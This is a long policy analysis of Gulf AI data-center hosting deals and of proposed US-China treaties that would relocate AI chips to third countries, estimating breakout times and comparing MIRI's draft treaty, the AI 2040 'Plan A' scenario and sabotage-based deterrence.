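|---|---|---|---|
| Host, site run by a state-owned company | 30 days | About 305 days | 388 days, if it rebuilds the site and can get new chips |
| Host, site run by a US cloud company | 86 days | About 361 days | 388 days, on the same conditions |
| United States | 11 days | 20 days | 20 days |
| China | 55 days | 103 days | 103 days |

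If the site goes down, the United States and China can fall back on their chips at home. The host has no such reserve, so a nine-month outage would cancel most of the advantage it gained from the site. A year-long outage would leave it slightly worse off than a country that started with no chips and built at the fastest planned speed.

The war also drives away the skilled workers a host would need. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15 percent of the UAE's AI talent was educated in the country, compared with over half in Saudi Arabia and over 90 percent in Israel. Foreign engineers can leave during missile attacks, which would slow a breakout just as a supplier withdrawing its staff would.

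None of this helps once someone has copied the weights, and destroying the campus afterwards would not stop them from using the copy. An attack can also hide the diversion of chips. After a fire, the operator can report that chips were destroyed when they were actually removed, and inspectors may be unable to enter for months. Location checks would not reveal the theft, since chips without power cannot respond wherever they are. Anyone keeping an inventory should ask for the serial numbers of destroyed chips and, where possible, the remains.

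No one can plan on a delay caused by an attack as a safeguard, although a treaty could deliberately use the same vulnerability. Iran, which was neither supplier nor host, tied its threat against Stargate to American attacks on its power plants, and its state media described the July strike as revenge for the bombing of a nuclear plant under construction at Darkhovin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*. The strike was not a response to misuse of AI chips. The risk to a hosted site therefore depends heavily on whom the supplier is fighting, which the host may have little influence over.

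### The host's bargaining power

A host country harmed by the supplier's war can ask for something in return. UAE officials had lobbied for easier access to chips for years. After the Iran war began, they approached the White House directly, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal. Their precedent was India, which gained trade benefits after becoming a major US defence partner in 2016. The UAE had received its new export status by just over four months into the war, partly as a reward for its wartime support. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that being a great partner against Iran does not show that a country can keep a data center secure.

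Attacks can also give the United States bargaining power over a host country, which then needs interceptors and American military help. In principle, the United States could have demanded inspections or customer records in exchange, but Just Security found no new security commitments from the UAE.

The war slowed construction and kept foreign companies away, which lengthens the host's breakout time for as long as the danger lasts. But it also helped remove the limit on how many chips G42 and the UAE government could import, which shortens breakout time, and those chips will remain after the repairs are finished. An estimate of breakout time made while a site is damaged should therefore come with a second estimate for the day its power returns, based on how many chips the host could have imported by then.

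## Design a treaty that moves chips to third countries

The Gulf arrangements protect the supplier against misuse of chips it has sold. A treaty between the United States and China would have to protect each country from the other, and moving chips abroad does not do that by itself. An engineer in California can start a training run in Abu Dhabi as easily as in Texas, so the owner's breakout time stays the same wherever the chips are. Moving chips helps only if someone other than the owner can shut the site down before a forbidden run finishes.

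### The proposals

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far smarter than humans. Its draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³ FLOP. Runs above 10²² FLOP but below these limits would need approval and monitoring. States would have to put every cluster above the 16-H100 threshold in a monitored site.

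The draft creates an Executive Council that decides by consensus and approves short-notice inspections of suspicious sites. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, so as the article is worded, either government could block an inspection of its own data centers. The other would then have to rely on satellites, informants, and whatever it could infer from the refusal.

Third countries play a small part in the draft, which mentions them as a place for key infrastructure that others could confiscate or destroy. A party that wants to leave must give a year's notice. Large data centers can otherwise stay where they are and remain privately owned as long as inspectors monitor them, according to MIRI's notes on the website for If Anyone Builds It, a book by two of the institute's leaders. Owners of small clusters might have to move them into a larger site and use them remotely.

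Relocation matters much more in *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. *AI 2040* presents this scenario, called Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, they first trace existing chips and gather them in licensed data centers, and each side inspects the other's. After a pause, they resume building data centers and training models under joint rules.

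*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes a passage in which China builds its new data centers in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. The planners choose these hosts because they want the countries "least secure against their rival's military intervention". The hosts receive money, jobs and a share in the AI economy. If the treaty collapses, the United States and Canada move to take over the Chinese sites, and China destroys its chips to keep the United States from getting them. The reverse happens in Mongolia. The scenario's term for this is "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction".

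The chips would also stop working unless the rival regularly sent them encrypted "continue" messages, according to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a largely sympathetic critique.

Plan A's hosts are not neutral, since Canada is an American ally and Mongolia borders only China and Russia. Scher and Thiergart consider a much smaller data center in a neutral country that both sides trust. It could check the large sites by rerunning samples of their declared work. With 500 GB300s, it could rerun a thousandth of what a site with 500,000 does. It would need 63 years to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP on its own, so the host would gain little computing power by seizing it. The bigger risk is theft of the owner's code, data and model weights, which the site can need to rerun a job.

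### The uranium that Iran shipped to Russia

The closest precedent for moving dangerous material to a third country is the nuclear deal that Iran signed with six world powers in July 2015. That December, Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and received natural uranium in return. The deal let it keep only 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. Iran also cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,100.

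Before the deal, American officials estimated that Iran would need two to three months to produce enough material for one bomb. John Kerry, then secretary of state, said the shipment alone had more than tripled that time. After the centrifuges were also removed, the estimate rose to about a year when the deal took effect in January 2016.

President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, but Iran kept within the uranium limits for another year. Astral Codex Ten says the deal "barely made it two years", which is right only for American participation. In May 2019 Washington threatened sanctions on anyone who helped Iran ship out its surplus, which made the route to Russia risky for the companies involved. Iran exceeded the 300-kilogram limit that July and began enriching uranium to 60 percent in April 2021. By early 2023 a Pentagon official put the breakout time at about 12 days.

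Russia did not send back the 11 tonnes of enriched uranium that Iran shipped out under the 2015 nuclear deal. Iran still got much closer to a bomb than it had been before the deal, because it kept some centrifuges and the knowledge to build better ones. Chip factories are the equivalent of those centrifuges. A treaty that moved a country's chips abroad but left its factories alone would limit its stock only until the factories had replaced those chips.

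The comparison fails in several other ways, most of which make chips harder to handle:

- Iran could not use its uranium once it was in Russia, but a chip's owner can keep using it over a network.
- Russia had plenty of enriched uranium already, so it gained no new power from Iran's. Mongolia would gain a frontier-sized AI cluster.
- Stored uranium earned Iran nothing. At the earlier assumption of $40,000 for each chip and its share of the server, 500,000 chips cost $20 billion, and their owner needs them working to recover the money.
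- Uranium keeps for millions of years. Chips fall behind newer ones within a few years and eventually break.

A stock of old chips still poses a risk because algorithms keep improving. The MIRI draft estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year.

### Which chips have to move

The breakout formula can be turned around to show how many chips a country may keep. If the other parties want a warning time of T, the country can keep at most

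N = C / (T × f × u)

chips outside their control. The table uses the earlier speed of 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second for each GB300 and ignores the time to set up the run.

| Forbidden run | Chips allowed for one month's warning | For six months | For one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 390 | 63 | 32 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,900 | 630 | 320 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 390,000 | 63,000 | 32,000 |

The United States has the equivalent of about 5.8 million GB300s and China about 1.1 million. To give each side a year's warning of a frontier-sized training run, the United States could keep about 0.5 percent of its chips at home and China about 3 percent. The rest would have to be in places where the other side could stop them from being used.

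The two governments would not find every chip, but Plan A estimates that they could trace 98.5 percent. If the governments held all the untraced chips, the United States would have 87,000 hidden GB300-equivalents and China would have 16,500. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 133 days on the US chips and almost two years on China's. A run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about three hours on the US chips and 17 hours on China's.

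Astral Codex Ten reports a much more reassuring estimate from the authors, that a covert project with the missing chips would need more than a decade. That is the time until the project sets off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, while the table gives the time to complete one run of a fixed size.

MIRI's low limit therefore depends on finding hidden chips, regardless of what happens to the known ones. *If Anyone Builds It* says intelligence services can probably find data centers as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 4,000 GB300s. A site just under that size could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days. The notes say clusters of fewer than 100 chips would likely be quite difficult to find.

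New production matters even more. If factories make 25 million H100-equivalents a year, the rate assumed earlier, they produce about 27,000 GB300-equivalents a day. A country that secretly received a little over one day's output would reach the limit on hidden chips that still leaves a year's warning. Plan A puts auditors in the factories to make sure new chips go to inspected sites. This is easier than searching for old chips because only a few companies make AI chips.

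The allowance would also have to shrink as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, an allowance of 32,000 chips should drop to about 130 after five years. MIRI's draft would restrict research on AI methods to prevent this. Plan A instead requires companies to publish their research and lets governments agree on what to forbid, so everyone, including any secret project, would get the better algorithms.

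Some chips might safely stay in their owner's country. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, calls for retrofit kits that would limit chips to running finished models. If the kits worked, data centers that only serve customers could stay near those customers without adding to the owner's training capacity. MIRI estimates in its notes that developing security mechanisms would take two to five years, and that fitting them to existing chips could take another one to two years if governments were already tracking the chips.

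A more drastic option is to destroy the chips and the factories. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild the whole industry, which would give others far more time to intervene. MIRI acknowledges in its draft that leaving chips in existence might make breakout too fast, but keeps them so that people can go on using existing AI models. It is optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the treaty would be enough. That optimism looks doubtful at 10²⁴ FLOP because, according to the table, a large site could break the limit before anyone had read the inspectors' report.

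### Who owns, guards and can stop the chips

Changing only who owns the chips hardly affects breakout time, because the seller can rent them back. Ownership mainly determines who bears the loss if someone destroys the chips, and a government that signed away ownership would face lawsuits at home. At $40,000 per GB300-equivalent, the current American stock would cost about $230 billion. A treaty should therefore specify who compensates whom before any chips move.

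The choice of guards matters more, and every option carries a risk. The owner's soldiers could hold off an attack until a forbidden run had finished. The host's police could seize the site, and with 500,000 chips the host's breakout time would be 86 days, the figure calculated for a US-run site in the Gulf. If the rival's army took the same site, it would need about as long to restart the chips and train a model, so Plan A puts American chips where China could capture them.

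Plan A would have the owner destroy its chips before the soldiers reach them, but a surprise attack might not leave enough time. Forethought worries instead that the owner will break the treaty and fly in troops to defend its data centers, so it proposes banning the owner's military from the host country and the surrounding region. The ban would make it easier to stop the owner from breaking out, but it would also make it easier for the rival to seize the chips.

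The "continue" messages could solve part of the problem. Once they stop, the chips become unusable, no matter who holds the building. But if American chips in Mongolia needed messages only from China, China could seize the site and keep the chips running by sending the messages itself. If the chips needed fresh messages from both the owner and the rival, neither country could use them alone, and the host couldn't use them either.

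The messages would have to be frequent. If each one kept 500,000 chips running for a week, a cheating owner could complete about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP after the rival stopped sending them, which is nearly a third of a frontier-sized run. Even hourly messages would allow 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the MIRI draft permits for an entire run. The switch would therefore enforce a high compute limit much better than a low one.

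One advantage of withholding messages is that a government can undo it. A site that cost $20 billion and lasts five years loses about $77 million in value for each week it sits idle, while destroying it on a false alarm would cost the full $20 billion. The parties could therefore agree to switch off the chips first and destroy them only if switching them off failed, which would also give them a few days to talk.

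Today's chips have no such switch, and Forethought points out that an owner planning to cheat might secretly disable it in advance. Inspectors would have to test it regularly, for example by switching off a randomly chosen rack.

### What the host gets, and what happens when a party leaves

A host will want something for taking the risk, and the form of compensation affects its breakout time. If it receives computing time, its engineers can practise on the machines. This could shorten the restart after a seizure, cutting the host's breakout time on 500,000 chips from 86 days to 40. Money, or access to AI models that run elsewhere, would not have this effect. The effect of offering jobs depends on the role, since electricians and guards learn much less about running a training cluster than network engineers do.

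When a party leaves the treaty, its chips can be returned, kept by the host or destroyed. Returning them after MIRI's one-year notice period would give the other parties a year to prepare, but only if the host held the chips for the whole year. If the host released them earlier, a party that had lawfully built empty data centers at home could install them within months. Confiscation would keep the chips from the departing party but make the host a new AI power.

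Plan A calls for destroying the chips built after the treaty began. In the interview, Kokotajlo describes the aim as a return to roughly the situation before the deal. Forethought reports that countries would also keep chips in "cold storage", safe from the rival, at their pre-deal shares. Relocation under Plan A therefore keeps breakout time from shrinking while the treaty lasts, but does not make it longer than it was when the treaty was signed. If the treaty began and ended with today's stocks, the United States could still finish a frontier-sized run in 20 days using a tenth of its chips.

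The destruction clause matters because so many chips accumulate under Plan A. Plan A estimates that computing power grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times faster. Forethought calculates that an explosion that would have taken a year without the treaty would take about two weeks if the treaty collapsed in 2033 with the chips intact, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

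The multiplier is an estimate about a process nobody has observed. If AI research depends less on computing power than the estimate assumes, the explosion would speed up less. But even a much smaller multiplier would shorten the breakout time, so a treaty that lets chips pile up would need ever faster detection to stay as safe as it was at the start.

Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, accepts part of this criticism. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, he concludes that building the extra data centers is worthwhile only if fast scaling brings large benefits, such as staying ahead of covert projects, and if both the verification and the threat of destruction are reliable.

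### Would anyone carry out the threat?

A threat to destroy the chips works only if the other side believes it. Forethought considers this the weakest part of Plan A. Suppose the United States has secretly broken the treaty and copied its new model weights to a safe place. If China destroyed the American data centers in response, the United States would destroy the Chinese ones, and China would lose an enormous investment without regaining the lead it had lost.

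Its relative position would also get worse. In the scenario, the United States has 35 percent of the world's computing power in 2040 and China has 20 percent, a ratio of less than two to one. If only the chips in cold storage survived, the ratio would be ten to one. Nuclear deterrence keeps the peace because each side expects retaliation if it attacks. Here, the expectation of retaliation would discourage the victim of a violation from enforcing the treaty.

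This argument assumes that China cares mainly about winning. If its leaders believed that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion would probably kill them too, they would have good reason to stop it almost regardless of the consequences. Forethought accepts this, but doubts that successive leaders would hold the belief firmly enough for decades. It suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers without human approval. Leaders could then no longer hesitate, but they would also lose the last chance to notice a mistake. That is a bad tradeoff when the evidence of a violation may be ambiguous.

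Evidence of an intelligence explosion would probably be ambiguous. Radar can detect a missile launch, but *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* argues that there is no comparably clear signal for an intelligence explosion, and that leaders might have to rely on experts who disagree. Each government would therefore suspect that the other might use the switch for unrelated reasons. If China depended less on AI chips than the United States, it might gain by destroying both sides' data centers during a trade war.

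Friedman adds in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that exposed data centers invite a first strike. A data center in Mongolia would not survive an attack, unlike the nuclear submarines that deter attacks because they would survive. A government that expected to lose its site might use the chips for a forbidden run first. Iran's 2026 strikes in the Gulf support the point about exposure but do not show how two nuclear powers would behave.

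A country whose data centers were struck first could still destroy the attacker's sites, though, because its missiles do not need the chips. The attacker would gain an advantage only if it could defend its own sites, had hidden enough chips elsewhere, or depended less on AI. The treaty could reduce the first two risks by limiting air defences around the sites and requiring a thorough search for hidden chips, but no similar measure would make both economies equally dependent on AI.

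A third AI power would complicate the treaty further. Forethought asks where Europe's data centers would go if Europe caught up. If some were within China's reach and others within America's, neither country could stop a European breakout alone, and the United States would have to trust China to destroy the ones China could reach.

The hosts have reasons to object too. Friedman complains that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations instead of sovereign states. They would be paid under the scenario, but they would have to accept a foreign army's right to attack targets on their soil. Mongolia would also need far more electricity. At the power use per chip given earlier, the current American stock of chips would draw 13 to 17 gigawatts, several times Mongolia's generating capacity. Any host large enough to supply that much power is also more likely to have the army and engineers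 to keep any chips it seizes.

### Sabotage without a treaty

Some strategists think the threat of sabotage already serves the purpose of such a treaty. Under their theory, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to disrupt the project. Those rivals could secretly corrupt a training run, attack the power supply or bomb the data center. These attacks are relatively easy, so, according to the theory, no great power can safely race ahead.

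*Can the U.S. and China deny AI* summarises the case for encouraging this. If no country can build superintelligence without being sabotaged, each has to proceed on terms that the others at least tacitly accept. That would slow development, leave more time for safety research and prevent a single country from dominating. On this view, governments should build up their ability to sabotage, explain in advance how they would escalate, and draw up attack plans.

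The theory is hard to reconcile with how the two countries behave today. American and Chinese companies keep training larger models, and neither government is publicly known to have wrecked the other's projects to prevent superintelligence. Supporters can reply that no project has come close enough to provoke an attack. If so, the deterrent has not yet been tested.

Deterrence by sabotage, like a treaty, works only if the rival can detect the project and disrupt it before it succeeds, but the rival must do so without inspectors or customer records. A state that fears sabotage can lengthen detection or response time by hiding its data centers, putting them underground or splitting a training run among several sites. The rival also may not dare to bomb a data center in Texas, because that would mean attacking a nuclear power's homeland.

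In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi calls the scenario's threat of destruction a version of MAIM. Inspectors would give earlier warning of a violation, and moving the data centers to a third country would let the rival destroy them without striking the owner's territory. Kokotajlo hopes the rival could do this without bloodshed or starting a world war. This improves on MAIM for the owner and the rival, but it shifts much of the danger to the host.

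### Would the United States and China sign?

Plan A's team does not expect it to happen. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives the team's odds of something like it happening as 5 to 20 percent, while Friedman reports 3 to 15 percent from individual members. He also cites the team's estimate that the deal, once signed, would have a 48 percent chance of breaking down or being badly weakened in its first decade. MIRI likewise acknowledges that the political will for its treaty does not exist today.

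Friedman's main objection is that Plan A gives China access to American research and time to catch up, which makes the deal attractive to China and hard for the United States to accept. China would see a version that preserved the American lead as containment. Better monitoring can't settle this, because it can only check whether a party is keeping its promises and doesn't give that party a reason to continue.

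China may also see no need for a deal. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and notes that China is ahead in batteries, industrial robots and electricity production. In a reply, a Plan A author concedes that the argument for Chinese participation would be much weaker if China caught up or didn't realise that a few months could be decisive. If China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal, since the side that is falling behind generally does.

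The same critique objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. A government that sees a dangerous training method in the other's data center can only argue, threaten or press the switch. Plan A's author replies that even research transparency and a mutual threat, with everything else left to negotiation, would be better than the present race, and offers to adopt a better institution if someone designs one. This is a fair defence of Plan A as a direction, but a weak defence of a treaty that exposes a large part of each side's economy to the other. The MIRI draft includes a dispute process, although the two vetoes could paralyse the Executive Council.

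Both MIRI and Friedman would start with smaller steps. MIRI proposes stages that begin with transparency and confidence-building and end with the full treaty. Friedman suggests crisis hotlines, inspections of declared civilian clusters, joint tests for specific dangerous capabilities, and reversible concessions. The small neutral data center would fit such an early stage because it would let the two governments practise inspecting each other's work before either had to put its main chips within the other's reach.

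## Judge whether today's sites could become treaty sites

A treaty between the United States and China that moved chips to third countries could use the large sites already under construction in the Gulf, but only if those sites met the six conditions in the table.

| Condition | UAE | Saudi Arabia | What exists today |
|---|---|---|---|
| China consents to the arrangement | Not met | Not met | Agreements between Washington and each host |
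| Both powers accept the host | Partly met | Partly met | Business ties with both, security ties with Washington |
| Both powers can inspect | Not met | Not met | Reports and monitoring for US officials |
| No single party can lift the conditions | Not met | Not met | US rules, which Washington changed twice in 2026 |
| Both powers have agreed how to disable the chips | Not met | Not met | The host can cut the power; Washington can stop deliveries |
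| The chips come from the parties' existing stock | Not met | Not met | New chips, with matching investment in the United States |

The scores are low partly because nobody designed the Gulf arrangements to pass such a test. Some failures would be much easier to fix than others.

### Inspection, conditions, off-switch and stock

China has no right to inspect either country's sites. G42 also bars Chinese nationals from working at its data centers, so it might not admit a Chinese inspector. The company could easily make an exception for inspectors, but that would relax a rule it has advertised in Washington.

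The conditions depend on one government, the United States, which exempted G42 from licensing in July 2026 and tightened its rules on Chinese customers in November. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule took effect the day it was published, with public comments to follow. Exporters now need a licence for chips going to a data center that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, equivalent to about 760 H100s. Data centers that already served Chinese companies on that scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future exports, which is why some press reports give a later starting date. The rule also formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule's control on exports of model weights.

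China had no say in either change, and it is not a party to the assurance agreement between Microsoft and G42.

The two powers also haven't agreed on a way to disable the chips. The host can cut the electricity, and Iran has shown that an outsider can disable a data center with drones. China could presumably do the same with missiles. Without a treaty, however, such a strike would be an attack on the UAE or Saudi Arabia, and China would have to decide whether stopping a violation was worth the risk of war.

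The last condition fails because the Gulf sites receive new chips while the American stock keeps growing. Hosting may slow that growth a little, since some of the chips would probably have gone to American data centers otherwise. But if the UAE keeps its pledge to make matching investments in the United States, it will help pay for an American data center for every one in Abu Dhabi. A relocation treaty would instead require one chip to leave the United States for each one that arrived in the Gulf.

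### Could both powers accept a Gulf host?

China has a stronger position in the Gulf than the chip agreements suggest. Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have spent nearly a decade building data centers and supplying telecom networks there, according to The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026). Much of that equipment still works, although G42 and others have turned to American partners. Cheap open-weight Chinese models also let Gulf companies use AI without accepting American conditions.

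Saudi Arabia and the UAE also have substantial political ties to China. Beijing hosted the talks at which Saudi Arabia and Iran restored relations in March 2023. Just Security calls the UAE a key swing state and notes that it made no visible concessions on its relationship with China or Russia in return for its new export status.

On AI security, however, the UAE has moved closer to Washington, mainly through Pax Silica, a US-led group that coordinates supply chains for chips, minerals and energy. BowerGroupAsia's *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies* reports that the UAE attended the launch in December 2025 without signing the declaration. The UAE then joined early in 2026. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of the group, called it an "economic security coalition" in remarks published by the Hudson Institute. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax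 Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) describes its aim as competing with China.

The group included 24 countries, the European Union and Taiwan after its June summit, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Taiwan's presence alone would make it hard for Beijing to see membership as neutral. Bean also reports criticism that the group is unfocused and non-binding. The lack of binding commitments is an advantage for a treaty, because membership would not legally prevent the UAE from admitting Chinese inspectors.

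The UAE signed the San Francisco Declaration, part of Pax Silica, in November 2026. The declaration proposes five working groups, on subjects that include security hubs and supply chains, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026). Qatar also signed, but Saudi Arabia is not among the ten signatories Combs lists, so it is slightly freer to present itself as a host for both sides.

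No Gulf government is known to have asked to host a treaty site. Gulf investments suggest that these states want more independence. MGX, the Abu Dhabi investor, has put more money into a Paris data center project anchored by Mistral, and the Saudi oil company Aramco has invested in the French quantum computing firm Pasqal. Just Security interprets these investments as interest in options outside the American and Chinese systems. A treaty site would give a Gulf state less independence because both powers would gain rights on its soil.

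Hosts could also be chosen on grounds other than neutrality. Plan A would put each power's chips where its rival could reach them, so it sends American chips to Mongolia. By that standard, the Gulf is a poor place for American chips because it is far from China and has American-supplied air defences. It would suit Chinese chips much better, since US forces are already nearby, but G42's commitments to Washington exclude Chinese hardware.

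### What the US-China talks have produced

China would have to give its consent in talks with the United States, and the two governments began discussing AI again in 2026. In May, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. At a September summit in Washington, they scheduled the dialogue for November and agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

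US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the US and China to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. The incident channel could one day carry a warning about a hosted site. But public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

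Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that Trump said they favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what those would be. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. Bessent mentions no result from the dialogue itself in the Reuters report.

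None of these agreements concerns the number of chips, their location or the size of training runs. The Chinese government has taken no known public position on American chips in the Gulf. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Bureau of Industry and Security presented its new rule as a way to stop Chinese companies from getting around American restrictions through data centers in third countries. Under a relocation treaty, Washington would have to treat some of those data centers as sites shared with China.

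Some supporters of the talks would keep chips out of them altogether. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) call for a regular exchange between technical experts in which neither side trades concessions and export controls are off the agenda. They point to a 2024 meeting in Geneva where American technical experts met Chinese political officials and the discussion drifted into trade. They report that Chris McGuire, the former White House official who criticised the July rule, wants the talks to go further and produce agreements that would probably put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. He too would leave out export controls.

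That separation may help the safety talks survive, but it leaves the two governments without a forum for discussing hosting. The security conditions on Gulf sites are mostly terms of export licences, so the governments can't discuss opening a site to joint inspection without discussing export controls.

### The case that hosting foreshadows relocation

States have already accepted foreign conditions on machines inside their borders. The Emirati company G42 removed its Huawei equipment and agreed to a monitoring system for American officials, even though Abu Dhabi could have treated both demands as interference. If the UAE can accept inspections by one foreign power in exchange for chips, it might accept inspections by a second in exchange for more chips, money or security guarantees.

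The US now sets similar conditions for chips in China. Under a US rule of January 2026, Chinese buyers of certain advanced chips have to vet their customers and keep prohibited users from using the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS revises export review policy for advanced AI chips* (2026). If Chinese companies bought large numbers of chips on these terms, it would set a notable precedent. So far they have ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip they can buy under license. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributes this to China's effort to develop its own chips, but the conditions may also have put buyers off.

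The sites and their staff would also be useful. A treaty that moved a large share of the American stock of AI chips would need many gigawatts of power, and Abu Dhabi is already planning for five. Its engineers are learning to screen customers, keep access logs and account for chips to a foreign government. The Middle East Institute sees the 2025 approvals as a framework that other countries could copy.

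Nuclear history offers the best precedent. In the 1950s the United States exported research reactors under bilateral agreements that gave it the right to inspect them. During the 1960s it transferred much of the inspection work to the IAEA through three-way agreements, beginning with Japan in 1963. A supplier's own conditions thus became part of an international system. But the IAEA already existed, the Soviet Union belonged to it, and both superpowers wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. AI has no comparable inspectorate, and the Gulf conditions are meant to keep out China, the country whose consent to a treaty matters most.

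### The case against

The United States entered the Gulf agreements to stay ahead of China. The Middle East Institute argues that the United States has to increase its total computing power through foreign partnerships to "outscale China". A treaty site is supposed to reassure China that the United States cannot suddenly pull ahead, so a Gulf site that helps the United States outscale China makes China harder to reassure.

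The agreements also reward the host for siding with the United States, as the UAE did over Chinese suppliers and again over Iran. Just Security expects Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states to seek the UAE's new export status. If they follow the UAE's example, several plausible hosts will be less acceptable to Beijing by the time anyone negotiates a treaty.

Growth also creates opponents of a treaty, because the Gulf companies, their lenders and their American customers all expect the chips to earn money. A treaty that capped total computing power or held chips idle would threaten those returns, and the host would probably demand compensation, even though the business would be only a few years old.

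Skeptics are probably right that today's sites won't become treaty sites. If Washington and Beijing wanted to relocate chips, using the Gulf sites could save them years of construction and some mistakes in learning to guard a site. But the current arrangements give neither government a new reason to relocate chips, and their security rules exclude China. Supporters are right on the narrower point that hosts will accept intrusive conditions when the reward is large enough, so a small trial is worth considering even though a treaty looks unlikely.

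### A trial in one hall

The smallest useful trial would use one separate hall with 88 servers of eight H200s each, or 704 chips in total. The United States already licenses H200s for sale to China, so Chinese inspectors would see little hardware that their country could not buy. The chips would take about six weeks to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP and more than a century to complete one of 10²⁷, so even seizing them would hardly bring anyone closer to a frontier-sized breakout. At the $40,000 per chip assumed earlier, the equipment would cost about $28 million.

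The owner would take the servers from a working data center in the United States instead of buying new ones. Without a cap on the American stock of chips, the move would be symbolic because the owner could replace the servers the next day. It would still show how long packing, shipping and restarting them take. The hall should hold no valuable model weights and have no network link to the operator's other sites. It would then stay just below the threshold in the November rule, even if a Chinese company used all its chips for a test job.

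American, Chinese and local inspectors could check all 704 serial numbers in a few days and use each chip's cryptographic key to confirm its identity. They would then check whether the hall's power use matched a declared training job. In the most informative test, the owner would secretly break a rule, for example by removing a server or starting an undeclared job, and the inspectors would try to detect it. Later, China would request a shutdown without warning and time how long the host took to cut the power. The trial would measure detection and response time, which are now almost entirely assumed.

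A circuit breaker on the hall's power line would be enough for the shutdown test. It would not stop a host that wanted to keep the chips running, but it could be installed without waiting for a new chip design.

| Change | US risk | China's risk | Host's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the hall's security conditions | Smugglers and critics learn where the gaps are | Almost none | The public learns of any past failure to comply |
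| Let both powers inspect the hall | Chinese officials learn about security procedures and meet staff they could recruit | It lends legitimacy to sites that Washington controls | Congress objects and Washington slows chip deliveries |
| Require all three governments to approve changes for one year | It can't tighten the rules for the hall after a new threat | It has to accept similar limits on a hall of its own | It may have to refuse a demand from Washington |
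| Let either power request a shutdown | China stops the hall for unrelated political reasons | A false alarm damages its credibility | The owner blames it for the interruption |

The third change would be the hardest to make credible, because a later US administration or Congress could override the promise. A one-year limit would at least reduce the temptation to do so.

Saudi Arabia may be the better place to start, because BIS could write the inspection into one of Humain's licences. In the UAE, an approved operator would have to volunteer or sign a separate contract. BIS might also have to authorise the visit in either country, since US rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export.

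China would have to offer something similar, or Congress would see the trial as a gift to China. It could open a hall with Huawei chips, though probably not at a G42 site. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could violate US export rules, so the hall's operator would want an assurance from Washington. The two governments could present the halls as parallel steps that each takes for its own reasons. MacCarthy and Schonander favour this approach for the safety talks.

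Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, but tariffs are likely to take up much of the agenda. The renewal of G42's licence-free access, which expires on 6 April 2027, is a more practical opportunity. Until then, BIS can make a joint inspection a condition of renewal.
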